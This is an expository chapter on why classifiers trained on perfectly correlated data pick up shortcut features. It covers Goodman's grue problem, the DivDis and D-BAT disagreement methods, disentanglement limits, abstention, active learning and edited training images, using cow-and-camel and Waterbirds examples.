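Control tests with unambiguous data showed that models with little pretraining already represented the grammatical features and could use them when no surface rule was available. When both kinds of rule fitted the data, these models relied on the surface rules. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly changed which features the model used, and did less to add new ones. In the two-number example, this would correspond to increasing *a* relative to *b* when both were already above zero.

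A learner can therefore acquire a useful bias from other data, in which grammar and surface form are not perfectly correlated, but not from the ambiguous sentences themselves. That other data is text written by people, and grammar affects its meaning, so a model can use grammar to predict missing words. The Redwood results suggest that the benefit is uneven, since Redwood's models had also learned from large amounts of text and still followed tone instead of truth.

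Earlier training can also teach a model an unhelpful association. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models given instructions from different subject areas learned to associate a subject area with sentence patterns common in it, although those patterns are not what makes an instruction belong to that area. Such a bias could make a model more likely to rely on the spurious feature in a later task.

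### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

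Goodman pointed out that "grue" seems contrived and "green" simple because of the language we speak. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would seem contrived to them because its definition includes a date.

The same thing can happen in the cow example. An animal is *at home* if it stands on its usual ground and *away* if it doesn't. In a language with words for "grass", "sand", "at home" and "away" but none for animals, the ground rule is still short, but the animal rule becomes "on grass and at home, or on sand and away". In a language with words for animals, "at home" and "away" but none for ground, the animal rule is short and the ground rule is long. All the training pictures show animals at home, so they fit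 both languages equally well.

For a network, the input format, architecture and starting weights take the place of a language. In the compression account too, the choice of language can decide the result under perfect correlation, however much data there is. Moving from one general-purpose description language to another changes the length of any rule by at most a fixed number of bits. People often treat this difference as unimportant because, with enough data, the corrections to a wrong rule take more bits than any fixed number. But under perfect correlation, the rule based on the ground never needs correcting.

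Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he proposed relying on the one whose terms have been used more in past predictions. A common objection is that this describes our habits without justifying them, since people who had always spoken of "grue" would have an equally good record of prediction so far.

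Entrenchment counts against rules such as "on grass and at home, or on sand and away". But for shortcuts, it gives no clear reason to choose "cow" over "grass", because both are familiar words with long records of use.

A record of similar *tasks* would be more useful. In Goodman's example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will expect the next bag to be uniform too, so one marble from it is enough to predict the rest. Similarly, suppose a learner has met 50 earlier photograph collections that included conflict cases, and the label followed the object in 48 of them and the background in 2. If the learner began with no opinion about how common each kind is, the standard estimate gives odds of 49 to 3, about 16 to 1, that the label in the next collection also follows the object. Pictures in which the object and background are perfectly correlated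 do not change those odds. The estimate is reliable only if the new collection resembles the old ones, and a pasture surveyor's photographs, for example, would not.

### Whether a successful preference is prior knowledge

One view is that any bias that leads a learner to the right feature is prior knowledge. This is true almost by definition if prior knowledge means any input beyond the training examples that treats C and S differently. A learner can do better than chance on the conflict cases only if it treats the two features differently. The finished classifier is the same whether a programmer wrote "use the animal" or chose an architecture that happens to have the same effect.

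On the opposing view, a general preference for simple rules contains no information about cows. An engineer can choose gradient descent without knowing what the pictures show, and the same procedure works on X-rays and film reviews. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls simplicity bias more a "design goal" than a bias, because it helps large models avoid fitting accidental patterns in their training data. That is a reason to want simplicity bias in nearly every task, whatever the features are.

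The farmer and the surveyor have identical folders, but the farmer wants to find cows and the surveyor wants to find pasture. A learner with a general preference for simplicity would give them both the same classifier, whereas knowledge about the task would lead to two different ones. So the opposing view is right that the preference is not knowledge about this task. But the preference alone can't solve the problem, because the classifier it leads to serves at most one of the two people.

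The question of knowledge arises when someone relies on the preference. A farmer who expects the network to learn the animal needs some reason to think that the animal is also the easiest feature to learn. The claim that the intended feature is usually the simple one is a claim about the world, and the evidence for it is mixed. Broad image patterns, tone of voice and the colour of grass can all be easier to learn than the intended feature. However, when colour caused the label in Lin and colleagues' coloured digits, ordinary training did well because it relied on colour. Kasetty and colleagues also found cases in which the complicated cue was the unreliable one.

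A preference learned in pretraining is harder to classify. A model that has learned from billions of words that grammar matters does seem to know something about language. But that knowledge is about text in general, so it leads the model to prefer the grammatical rule even when the person who made the labels was checking for the word "the".

Knowing a learner's preferences can be useful even when they are wrong. Suppose a developer wants a classifier for lying, but some other feature will inevitably be perfectly correlated with lying in the training examples. The developer could use the strength scores to choose a feature that the model uses even less than lying, which rules out tone and language. The model would then probably learn to detect lies, because the developer knew both its preferences and which feature was intended.

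## Unlabelled data and sets of competing rules

A developer who doesn't know which feature a network prefers can train two networks that both fit the labelled data but give different answers wherever the labels allow it. This method needs conflict cases, but they can be unlabelled. The farmer, for example, might have another folder of unsorted photographs, some of which show cows on a beach.

### Two ways to make rules differ

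Two methods from 2022 use this idea. DivDis, the two-branch network from Lee and colleagues, learns both rules at the same time. D-BAT, introduced in *Agree to Disagree* by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains another to fit the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first network on unlabelled pictures:

penalty = −log( p₁(cow) × p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) × p₂(cow) )

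Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to each label. The sum in brackets is the chance that their labels would differ if each network drew its label at random from its own probabilities.

For a picture of a cow on sand, the first network, which has learned the ground rule, gives "camel" a probability of 0.95. If the second network does the same, the sum is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and the penalty is 2.35. If it gives "cow" a probability of 0.95, the sum is 0.905 and the penalty is 0.10. Training therefore pushes the second network towards "cow" for this picture and, by the same calculation, towards "camel" for a camel on grass. Of the four candidate rules, only the animal rule gives both answers. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two features that always match in training, provided the unlabelled inputs combine them in new ways.

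The penalty applies to every unlabelled picture, including ordinary ones. If the folder also contains a cow on grass, both networks should classify it as "cow", but if each assigns that label a probability of 0.95, they receive the full penalty of 2.35.

DivDis avoids this by looking at many unlabelled pictures together. Its penalty is the *mutual information* between the two branches, which measures how much the answers of one reveal about the answers of the other:

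I = Σ p(*a*, *b*) × log[ p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) × p(*b*)) ]

Here p(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled pictures for which one branch answers *a* and the other answers *b*. With one unlabelled picture from each cell of the table, the two rules answer as follows:

| **Picture** | **Ground rule** | **Animal rule** |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Camel | Cow |
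| Camel on grass | Cow | Camel |

Each pair of answers occurs once, so p(*a*, *b*) is always ¼ = ½ × ½. Every logarithm is therefore zero, and so is the mutual information. Two copies of the ground rule would have a mutual information of log 2, or about 0.69, and so would the ground rule and its exact opposite. Lee and colleagues chose this penalty because it also penalises a rule that reverses another rule's answers, which still relies on the same feature.

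The full DivDis loss is the sum of the error of both branches on the labelled pictures, the mutual information, and an optional third term that stops a branch from giving nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same label. Two adjustable weights balance the three terms.

### Tests on fully correlated data

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. They made the correlation between bird and background perfect by removing every training picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and they used the benchmark's validation pictures as unlabelled data. The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a model does worst.

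| **Method** | **Worst-group accuracy** |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two networks | 34.8% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The comparison is somewhat unequal because most of the other methods didn't use the unlabelled pictures. DivDis also used extra labels to select a branch, but these don't explain its result. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to two independently trained networks, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned to rely on the background.

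The DivDis experiments also used images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. DivDis reached over 75% accuracy when the photograph determined the correct label, while ordinary training, Just Train Twice and Group DRO stayed at chance, 50%. On a similar set of images, Pagliardini and colleagues report 73.3% for D-BAT. This fell to 58.0% when the photographs in the unlabelled images showed other things, such as frogs and cats. These results date from 2022 and 2023 and are for small image networks.

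In each case, the final choice still depended on a person or on labelled data. For Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues used a few labels. For the digits and photographs, they also showed that a person could choose using a heat map of a single training image. The map marked the digit for one branch and the photograph for the other, so the right branch depended on which of the two the person wanted to classify. The D-BAT figures are for the network that did better on validation data, which can separate the two networks only if it includes labelled conflict cases.

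The improvement on real chest X-rays was much smaller. DivDis raised the AUC for pneumothorax without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, and left the AUC with a drain almost unchanged (0.902 against 0.904). Drains and pneumothorax are far from perfectly correlated in those images, so they don't test the hardest case. Lee and colleagues also picked the unlabelled images so that half of them had drains, which requires knowing that drains are the suspected shortcut.

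### The mix of unlabelled pictures

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), examines when these methods find the right rule. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Let *r* be the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut rule and the correct rule agree. All the unlabelled inputs are conflict cases when *r* = 0, half are when *r* = 0.5, and none are when *r* = 1.

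Proposition 1 of Benoit and colleagues concerns what the next rule learns after the first has learned the shortcut. The data are points in a square. A point's horizontal position determines its label, its height is the shortcut, and the training data fill two diagonally opposite quarters. Every rule is a straight line through the centre. To compare DivDis fairly with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues use a version of DivDis that also trains its rules one after the other.

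| **Unlabelled data** | **D-BAT learns** | **DivDis learns** |
|---|---|---|
| Only conflict cases (*r* = 0) | The correct rule | A diagonal line |
| Half conflict cases (*r* = 0.5) | The shortcut, reversed | The correct rule |

D-BAT fails at *r* = 0.5 because its penalty also applies to ordinary inputs, such as the cow on grass, which make up half of the unlabelled data. With a strong enough penalty, the network learns to disagree with the shortcut on those inputs too, even though this means getting the labelled data wrong. DivDis fails at *r* = 0 because the correct rule then contradicts the shortcut on every unlabelled input. Each rule's answer determines the other's, so their mutual information is as high as it can be. The diagonal line cuts each empty quarter in half, which makes its answers independent of the shortcut's but gets half of the conflict cases wrong.

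On images of digits and photographs, accuracy followed the same pattern and dropped by up to 30 percentage points as *r* moved away from each method's best value. Benoit and colleagues found a much smaller effect on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut. Each method again did better at its predicted value, but by less than two points. D-BAT scored 84.6% at *r* = 0 and 82.8% at *r* = 0.5, while the DivDis variant scored 84.8% and 86.1%.

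Someone who knew *r* could choose the better penalty. This would help to represent C and S separately, but it wouldn't reveal which is which, because *r* is only the rate at which they agree and stays the same if they are swapped. But unlabelled photographs don't come with a value of *r*, and estimating it requires some idea of what the two features are.

### Many different rules, all wrong

Even a large collection of different rules may not include a good one. Proposition 2 in the same work shows that, for *n* unlabelled inputs with two possible labels, there can be 2*n* − 1 rules that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the inputs, and are each right on at most half.

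With four unlabelled pictures, two of cows on sand and two of camels on grass, the seven rules are easy to list:

- One rule calls all four animals cows, and another calls them all camels. Each is right twice.
- The ground rule is wrong all four times.
- Four more rules each get one cow and one camel right. There are two ways to choose the cow and two ways to choose the camel.

Any two of these rules agree on at most two pictures, so the collection is as varied as DivDis requires, but no rule in it does better than chance. The last four rules, which treat two cows on sand differently, are less contrived than they may look, because a photograph contains thousands of details and a flexible network can use any of them to tell one cow from another.

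The proposition shows that such a collection can exist, but not that training would produce one, and networks tend to find orderly rules. Benoit and colleagues measured this by training two networks from different starting weights on the labels that a rule assigns, then checking how often the networks agreed on new images. For labels that were random outside the original training set, the networks agreed 63% of the time. For the rules that D-BAT and DivDis had found, they agreed 82% and 81% of the time, almost the same as the 83% for the correct rule. Yet the rules from D-BAT and DivDis, though well suited to the networks, were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate.

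The results here also depend on which features a network tends to learn. On fully correlated Waterbirds and on a collection of household objects, switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the next best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No single combination was best on both, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, didn't predict which would do well. Training more rules did not close the gap. With its next-best network, D-BAT scored 57.1% on Waterbirds whether it trained two rules or five.

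More branches can help if the data contain more shortcuts. Lee and colleagues joined four small images into one, and each of the four predicted the label perfectly in training. Going from two branches to four raised the best accuracy for the house-number image from 66.5% to 75.1%. For the hardest image, a photograph, the best accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

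In one experiment from their critique, Benoit and colleagues reversed the ranking of two kinds of network by changing only the unlabelled images. The networks were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network with nothing built in for handling images, and ResNet18, a standard image network. The researchers started from two wrong rules, one easy for MLPs to learn and one easy for ResNets, and kept only training images on which both rules agreed with the correct one. They then trained each network with D-BAT on two sets of unlabelled images.

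| **In the unlabelled images, the correct rule always contradicts** | **MLP accuracy** | **ResNet18 accuracy** |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that MLPs favour | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The rule that ResNets favour | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first network learns the wrong rule that training favours, and the next network is trained to contradict that rule on the unlabelled images. This leads to the correct rule only if it happens to conflict with the first network's rule on those images. Both networks are trained on the same labelled data, so those data can't be used to tell which network is better.

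### Later work on disagreement

More recent research has improved the search for differing rules, or tried to do without separate unlabelled data. Gradient descent can't directly maximise the number of disagreements between rules, so researchers use smooth penalties as substitutes. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that for two penalties related to D-BAT's, minimising the penalty may fail to maximise disagreement when there are more than two classes. With two classes, such as cows and camels, minimising either penalty does maximise disagreement.

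Marchant and colleagues propose the penalty −log(1 − p₂(*y*)), where p₂(*y*) is the probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer, *y*. They prove that it works for any number of classes. In tests on 130 combinations of dataset and model, it found the largest disagreement almost 80% of the time. D-BAT's penalty reduces to the same formula when the first model is completely certain, but they note that D-BAT's penalty has no general guarantee. A better penalty finds a differing rule more reliably, but it adds no information about which rule is right.

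*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) replaces the unlabelled set with hard examples from the training data and encourages the models to disagree on them. The method improved accuracy on several altered versions of ImageNet. Under perfect correlation it would face the same difficulty as Just Train Twice, because a hard example might be a blurry cow on grass, where the animal and the background both indicate the same label and a rule that disagrees is wrong.

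*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also tests methods for learning varied features without assumptions about the task. The methods overcame spurious correlations in simple settings, and one of them beat ordinary ensembles on images. In language modelling, though, none of the variants did better than an ensemble of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

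### Separating features without any labels

DivDis and D-BAT need labels to ensure that each rule fits the training data. *Disentangled* representation learning is meant to separate the features using pictures alone. It describes each picture with a few numbers, one for each independent source of variation, such as the size of the animal or the greenness of the ground. If it worked reliably, C and S would be separate before training on the labels began.

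In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose that size, *z*₁, and greenness, *z*₂, are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two mixtures:

*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

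The mixtures *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same bell curve as *z*₁ and *z*₂. Any procedure that draws pictures from *z*₁ and *z*₂ can be rewritten to draw the same pictures from *u* and *v*, so you cannot tell from any collection of pictures which pair generated them. The theorem covers independent factors in general. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method. They could not identify the good models without labels.

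The yes/no features have the same problem. If all four cells of the table are equally common, the animal is independent of the ground, and also of whether the animal is "at home", meaning on its usual ground. Independence therefore gives no reason to prefer describing the pictures by animal and ground over describing them by animal and whether it is at home. DivDis can do better because its branches must also fit the labels. Every training picture shows an animal at home, so a branch that responded only to that feature would give cows and camels the same answer and couldn't fit the labels.

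If *z*₁ and *z*₂ have correlation ρ, they are no longer independent, but *u* and *v* still are (when the two factors jointly follow a bell curve), with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The mixtures then suit a method that looks for independent numbers better than the true factors do. At ρ = 1, *v* never varies, and *u* alone describes both the animal and the ground. Frederik Träuble and colleagues found such mixing in practice in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021). Standard methods tended to encode two factors together when they were correlated in the training images, but a small number of labels for the factors was enough to correct this afterwards.

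*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) starts from a disentangled representation and adds noise along the directions that match the shortcut, so that the classifier stops depending on them. It reports leading results on standard benchmarks without shortcut labels or conflict cases. By the two-worlds argument, these results must rely on some assumption that distinguishes shortcuts from causal features.

Unlabelled conflict cases can help a learner represent C and S separately, but by the same argument they can't establish which one determines the label. An unlabelled photograph of a cow on sand is the same in World 1, where the animal determines the label, and in World 2, where the ground does. Adding a million such photographs would leave the data identical in the two worlds, so DivDis would end up with the same two branches in both.

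### Acting on several rules without selecting one

A classifier can keep both rules instead of choosing one, answer when they agree, and otherwise abstain or ask a person. If the correct rule is among those it keeps, every answer on which they all agree is correct, in both World 1 and World 2. The two-worlds proof doesn't apply to this classifier because it assumes one that always answers.

Keeping both rules and abstaining when they disagree reduces *coverage*, the share of inputs that get an answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new pictures are conflict cases. In World 1, using the ground rule alone gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. Keeping both rules gives 900 correct answers and 100 abstentions, or 90% coverage. At a beach where 900 of the 1,000 pictures are conflict cases, coverage falls to 10%.

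Coverage also falls as the list of possible shortcuts grows. Suppose the classifier keeps one rule for the animal and one for each shortcut, and each shortcut independently matches the animal in 90% of new pictures:

| **Number of shortcuts** | **Coverage** |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

If a system answers only when all its rules agree, and it keeps every rule that fits the training data, it will answer only for inputs very similar to those in training. Someone therefore has to limit the set of rules. But if the set is too small, its rules may all rely on spurious features and agree on a wrong answer. For example, a rule based on the colour of the ground and another based on its texture would both classify a cow on sand as a camel.

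Abstentions can also fall on the cases that matter most. Suppose one rule perfectly detects a collapsed lung and another perfectly detects the drain. In the chest X-ray counts given earlier, they would agree on 14,129 of the 25,596 images, so coverage would be 55%. All 973 patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain would be among the abstentions. Abstaining is better than calling them healthy, but a radiologist would have to read 11,467 images to find them.

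When two equally plausible rules conflict on a case, guessing is wrong half the time, so asking is worthwhile if its burden is less than half the harm of an error. If one rule is nine times as plausible as the other, following it is wrong a tenth of the time, so the burden of asking must be less than a tenth of that harm.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement training lowers networks' confidence where it should be low. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five types of object and showed them images of other things. Ordinary ensembles often gave an answer with a probability above 0.9, while most of the probabilities from D-BAT were below 0.7. D-BAT reduced accuracy on the familiar types by less than one point. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies a similar method to satellite and aerial images. It blurs about 30%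 of the training images at random and trains several outputs to be right on the clean images and to disagree on the blurred ones. Both studies concern unfamiliar inputs, whereas a cow on sand combines two familiar things. Networks trained to disagree on blurred images might still agree on the cow.

When a classifier has to answer, it can choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it still can't guarantee better than a coin toss when the rules conflict. Unequal losses often make the choice clearer. Suppose a missed pneumothorax is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Whenever the lung rule and the drain rule disagree, answering "pneumothorax" risks a loss of 1 and answering "healthy" risks a loss of 100. The cautious classifier therefore flags every image with a collapsed lung *or* a drain, which is the "cow or grass" rule again. In the X-ray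 counts it would flag 13,159 images, of which 2,665 show the disease. Most of the false alarms come from the drain rule, which no doctor would take seriously, but a worst-case calculation ignores how plausible each rule is.

If a set of rules contains the correct one, the error rate of any rule in the set on new pictures can't exceed its largest rate of disagreement with another member. With 100 conflict cases in 1,000 pictures, the ground rule and the animal rule disagree on 10%, so neither can have an error rate above 10%. Pagliardini and colleagues derive D-BAT from this bound, using the set of all rules that fit the training data. The quality of the penalty matters because a poor search that found a rule with only 6% disagreement would suggest a maximum error of 6% when the true error could be 10%.

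Keeping several rules is especially useful if different people want different things from the same data. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) train a network with many outputs, then weight each output by *e*^(−*L*), where *L* is its total error on a few examples that the user has labelled. Suppose the farmer labels three conflict cases. The animal rule makes no errors and the ground rule makes three, so their weights become 95% and 5%. The surveyor's labels for the same pictures would reverse those weights, without any retraining. The method can't recover a rule that no output or combination of outputs approximates.

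## New labels, experiments and edited inputs

The farmer labelled three conflict cases, but fewer can be enough. The number depends on which rules are still possible. One labelled cow on sand is enough to choose between the animal and ground rules, but choosing among all four candidate rules takes two labels:

| **Label for the cow on sand** | **Label for the camel on grass** | **Rule that remains** |
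|---|---|---|
| Cow | Camel | The animal |
| Camel | Cow | The ground |
| Cow | Cow | Cow or grass |
| Camel | Camel | Cow and grass |

One label has only two possible values, so it can't pick out one of four rules. Finding one rule among *N* takes at least log₂ *N* labels in the worst case. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies a procedure that is meant to get close to this minimum by always labeling the input that splits the remaining rules most evenly.

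Suppose we know that the label follows exactly one of eight features, all perfectly correlated in training. We can number the features in binary, from 000 to 111. In the first new picture, every feature whose first digit is 1 points to "cow" and the rest point to "camel". If an annotator answers "cow", the right feature's number starts with 1. Two more pictures reveal the other two digits. By the same method, 37 features need at most six labels and a thousand features need ten.

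If more than one feature might matter, every empty cell needs its own label, so ten features would require 1,022 labels instead of four.

Constructing these pictures requires knowing the candidate features and how to vary them, but not which one is causal. An incomplete list of features can mislead. If the sky was always blue over the pastures, a picture of a cow on a beach under a blue sky, labelled "cow", rules out the ground as the causal feature but not the sky.

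When some labels are wrong, more are needed. If annotators get 5% of labels wrong, a set of six labels contains at least one error 26% of the time. Asking three annotators about each picture and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 4%, provided that their mistakes are independent. Nowak also analyses a method that lowers a rule's weight whenever the rule disagrees with an answer, instead of eliminating it. With this method, the number of labels needed still grows only with log *N*.

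### Choosing from the pictures at hand

A folder of existing photographs may not contain the most informative ones. Suppose there are 37 candidate features, and in every photograph just one of them disagrees with the rest. Each label then tests a single feature, so finding the right one can take 36 labels, instead of the six needed when each label rules out about half of the remaining candidates.

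Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, give a geometric example of the same problem. Each possible rule is a straight line that separates "yes" points from "no" points in a plane. The *n* available points lie on a curve, so a line can separate any one of them from the rest. A learner that can ask only about those points may need about *n* labels, but one that can ask about any point in the plane needs only about log *n*, using a form of binary search. If each rule instead labels one short stretch of a line "yes" and everything else "no", the learner may have to try the stretches one by one even if it can ask about any point.

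A network can also help choose which photographs to label. *Uncertainty sampling* selects the inputs on which the network is least confident. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tried it on Waterbirds, with 95% of the birds on their usual background. When the network had been pretrained on other images, the method selected mismatched birds far more often than chance and matched the accuracy of random labelling with a fifth as many labels. Without pretraining, it did no better than random labelling, or did worse. They suggest that pretraining helps because the network already represents bird and background in a way that makes them easy to separate.

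Low confidence doesn't reliably identify conflict cases, though. A classifier that gives the animal and the ground equal weight scores a cow on sand at exactly zero, so that picture would be selected for labelling first. But a classifier that uses only the ground is as confident about a cow on sand as about a camel on sand, so the picture would not be selected. Comparing two rules, as DivDis does, avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis with between 4 and 128 labels for the unlabelled images.

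Even the right labels may have little effect on a large network. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 more in batches of 100. Conflict cases made up 3.6% of the examples chosen at random and 30% to 54% of those chosen by three more selective methods. But on images that join a digit to a photograph, all three methods reached only about 41% accuracy on conflict cases, compared with 25% for random choice.

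Chew and Wang give two reasons why adding new labels may have little effect. A batch of 100 makes up about 2% of the training data, so it contributes little to the total error. A large network can also memorize the exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everything else. Training may therefore not find the rule based on the animal, even when one label logically rules out the rule based on the ground. To address this, they keep each new batch separate and train the network so that a learning step on the older data also reduces its error on the new batch. This raised accuracy on conflict cases from 41.0% to 68.8% with the best of the selection methods.

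### Changing one feature and keeping the other

Someone who can't find a case where the two features conflict can try to make one. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes an early attempt by Baum and Lang, whose program generated handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were unrecognizable hybrids of several characters. An annotator would have the same trouble labeling an animal that is half cow and half camel, because the instructions don't cover it.

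Invented inputs are less of a problem when a laboratory supplies the answer. Settles also describes a "robot scientist" that chose a mutant yeast strain and a mixture of nutrients, ran the experiment and recorded whether the yeast grew. Choosing experiments this way cut the cost of materials to a third of what it would have been if the robot had always run the cheapest experiment, and to a hundredth of the cost of random experiments.

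Experiments also change one feature while holding the others fixed, whereas photographs that people happen to find may differ in several. For example, a cow on a beach may differ from a cow in a pasture in lighting or distance from the camera, as well as in background. For images, Chalupka and colleagues define setting C to a new value as replacing the image with one in which C has that value and S keeps its original value.

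Chalupka and colleagues' method for learning a visual cause has two stages. In the first, the researcher takes one image from each observational class, which is a set of images that predict the behaviour equally well. The researcher shows that image to the system under study, such as a neuron, measures how often the behaviour follows, and assigns the same value to every other image in the class. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from a negligible set of exceptions, images in the same observational class also have the same causal effect. In their example with vertical and horizontal bars, four experiments are therefore enough to label every image.

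The second stage repeats four steps:

1. Train a network to predict each image's causal effect.
2. Pick some images and choose a different effect for each.
3. Search for a similar image that, according to the network, would have the chosen effect.
4. Test the new image on the real system, add the result to the training data and start again.

Almost 40% of the altered images failed to produce the chosen effect in the first round, but by the twentieth round only about 6% failed. The network had learned to add and remove the horizontal bars, which caused the behaviour, and to ignore the vertical bars, which were only correlated with it.

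If one coin had controlled both bars, the first stage would have tested only the two combinations of bars already in the data. The second stage could still work, because a network that relied on the vertical bar would erase it and leave the horizontal one, and the test would show that the behaviour hadn't changed.

The method assumes that the image influences the behaviour. An X-ray influences a radiologist's verdict but not the disease itself. Erasing a drain or the edge of the lung from the picture doesn't change whether the patient has a collapsed lung. Experiments on images can therefore show which feature a radiologist responds to, but not which is the better sign of the disease.

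### Features that nobody can vary separately

This kind of experiment is difficult for some pairs of features. For example, C might be the average brightness of an image and S the presence of a certain shape. Both depend on the same pixels, so removing the shape means adjusting other pixels to keep the brightness constant. Chalupka and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be impossible to change C without changing S. Photographs of faces are a practical example, because an editor can't swap a person's gender as if it were a separate layer of the picture.

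Other features are inseparable by definition. Chalupka and colleagues point out that *x* and 2*x* can't be two distinct causes. The same goes for a length in centimetres and in millimetres. No conflict case is possible or needed, since a rule based on either feature gives the same answers.

Age, period and cohort are harder to separate, because no experiment can make someone older while keeping the current year and their birth year the same. But researchers can experiment on a factor that one of the three stands for. For example, if death rates fell in a certain period because of a new treatment, a trial that gives the treatment to only some patients can show its effect.

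Features that can be separated in principle, but not yet in practice, still pose a risk. A classifier could later receive an input that separates them, and the training data would not determine the right answer.

### Edits that keep the old label

An edited picture can be labelled by a person who looks at the new picture, which is an experiment on the annotator, or by a program that copies the original's label. Copying takes far less work, because once someone judges that backgrounds don't matter, the program can turn every training picture into a labelled conflict case. That judgement is prior knowledge, and it would be wrong for the surveyor.

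Alavi analyses what happens when the edits deal with only some of the shortcuts. A shortcut is *covered* if the edits randomize it, so that it no longer predicts the label. In Alavi's model, the weight of a covered shortcut drops to zero. The remaining features add or subtract the squares of their sizes, as before. Suppose that the squares are 5 for the animal, 6 for the ground and 4 for the sky. Pastures have blue skies and deserts white ones, and a positive score means that the classifier correctly answers "cow":

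| **Picture of a cow** | **No edits** | **Sky covered** | **Ground covered** |
|---|---|---|---|
| On grass, blue sky | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| On grass, white sky | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| On sand, blue sky | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| On sand, white sky | −5 | −1 | 1 |

Covering the sky makes the classifier wrong about a cow on sand under a blue sky, which it had classified correctly only because the sky helped the animal outweigh the ground. Researchers call this the *Whac-a-Mole* effect, since suppressing one shortcut exposes the harm done by another. The lowest score in the table still rises from −5 to −1, and Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as coverage grows. Covering the ground alone is enough for the classifier to get all four pictures right, because the animal outweighs the sky.

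Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background that matched the label in 95% of the training pictures and a watermark that matched it in 90%. Covering only the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with only the background covered, to 85.8% with only the watermark covered, and to 98.2% with both covered.

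The effect was much larger in another test, where a network learned to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts. Covering four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

### One wrong edit in a thousand

An editing program can damage the animal when it changes the background. A *validator*, which may be a person or another model, therefore checks each edit and rejects any that change the correct label. A *false accept* is an edit that passes this check but should have failed.

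Suppose the edits have changed the ground but not the sky, and the sky still matches the label perfectly. The editor accidentally turns one cow into a camel, and the validator approves the picture with the label "cow". The training data now contain a mislabelled conflict case showing a camel under a blue sky. The animal rule disagrees with this picture's label, while the sky rule still fits every picture.

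Alavi proves that a single false accept can in this way make the maximum-margin classifier ignore the causal feature entirely. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one false accept drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent, when the classifier first fitted the bad example. The effect requires that the classifier fit every example and that the uncovered shortcut match the label perfectly. Penalizing large weights made the classifier less sensitive to false accepts, and one genuine picture that breaks the remaining correlation gives the causal feature some weight again.

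Alavi gives a formula for how many false accepts the classifier can tolerate when the uncovered shortcut is imperfect. For a single uncovered shortcut and a causal feature that is almost always right, the limit is about 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of pictures in which the shortcut matches the label. The limit is therefore zero at ρ = 1, and about 10% of the edits if 10% of pictures have a misleading watermark.

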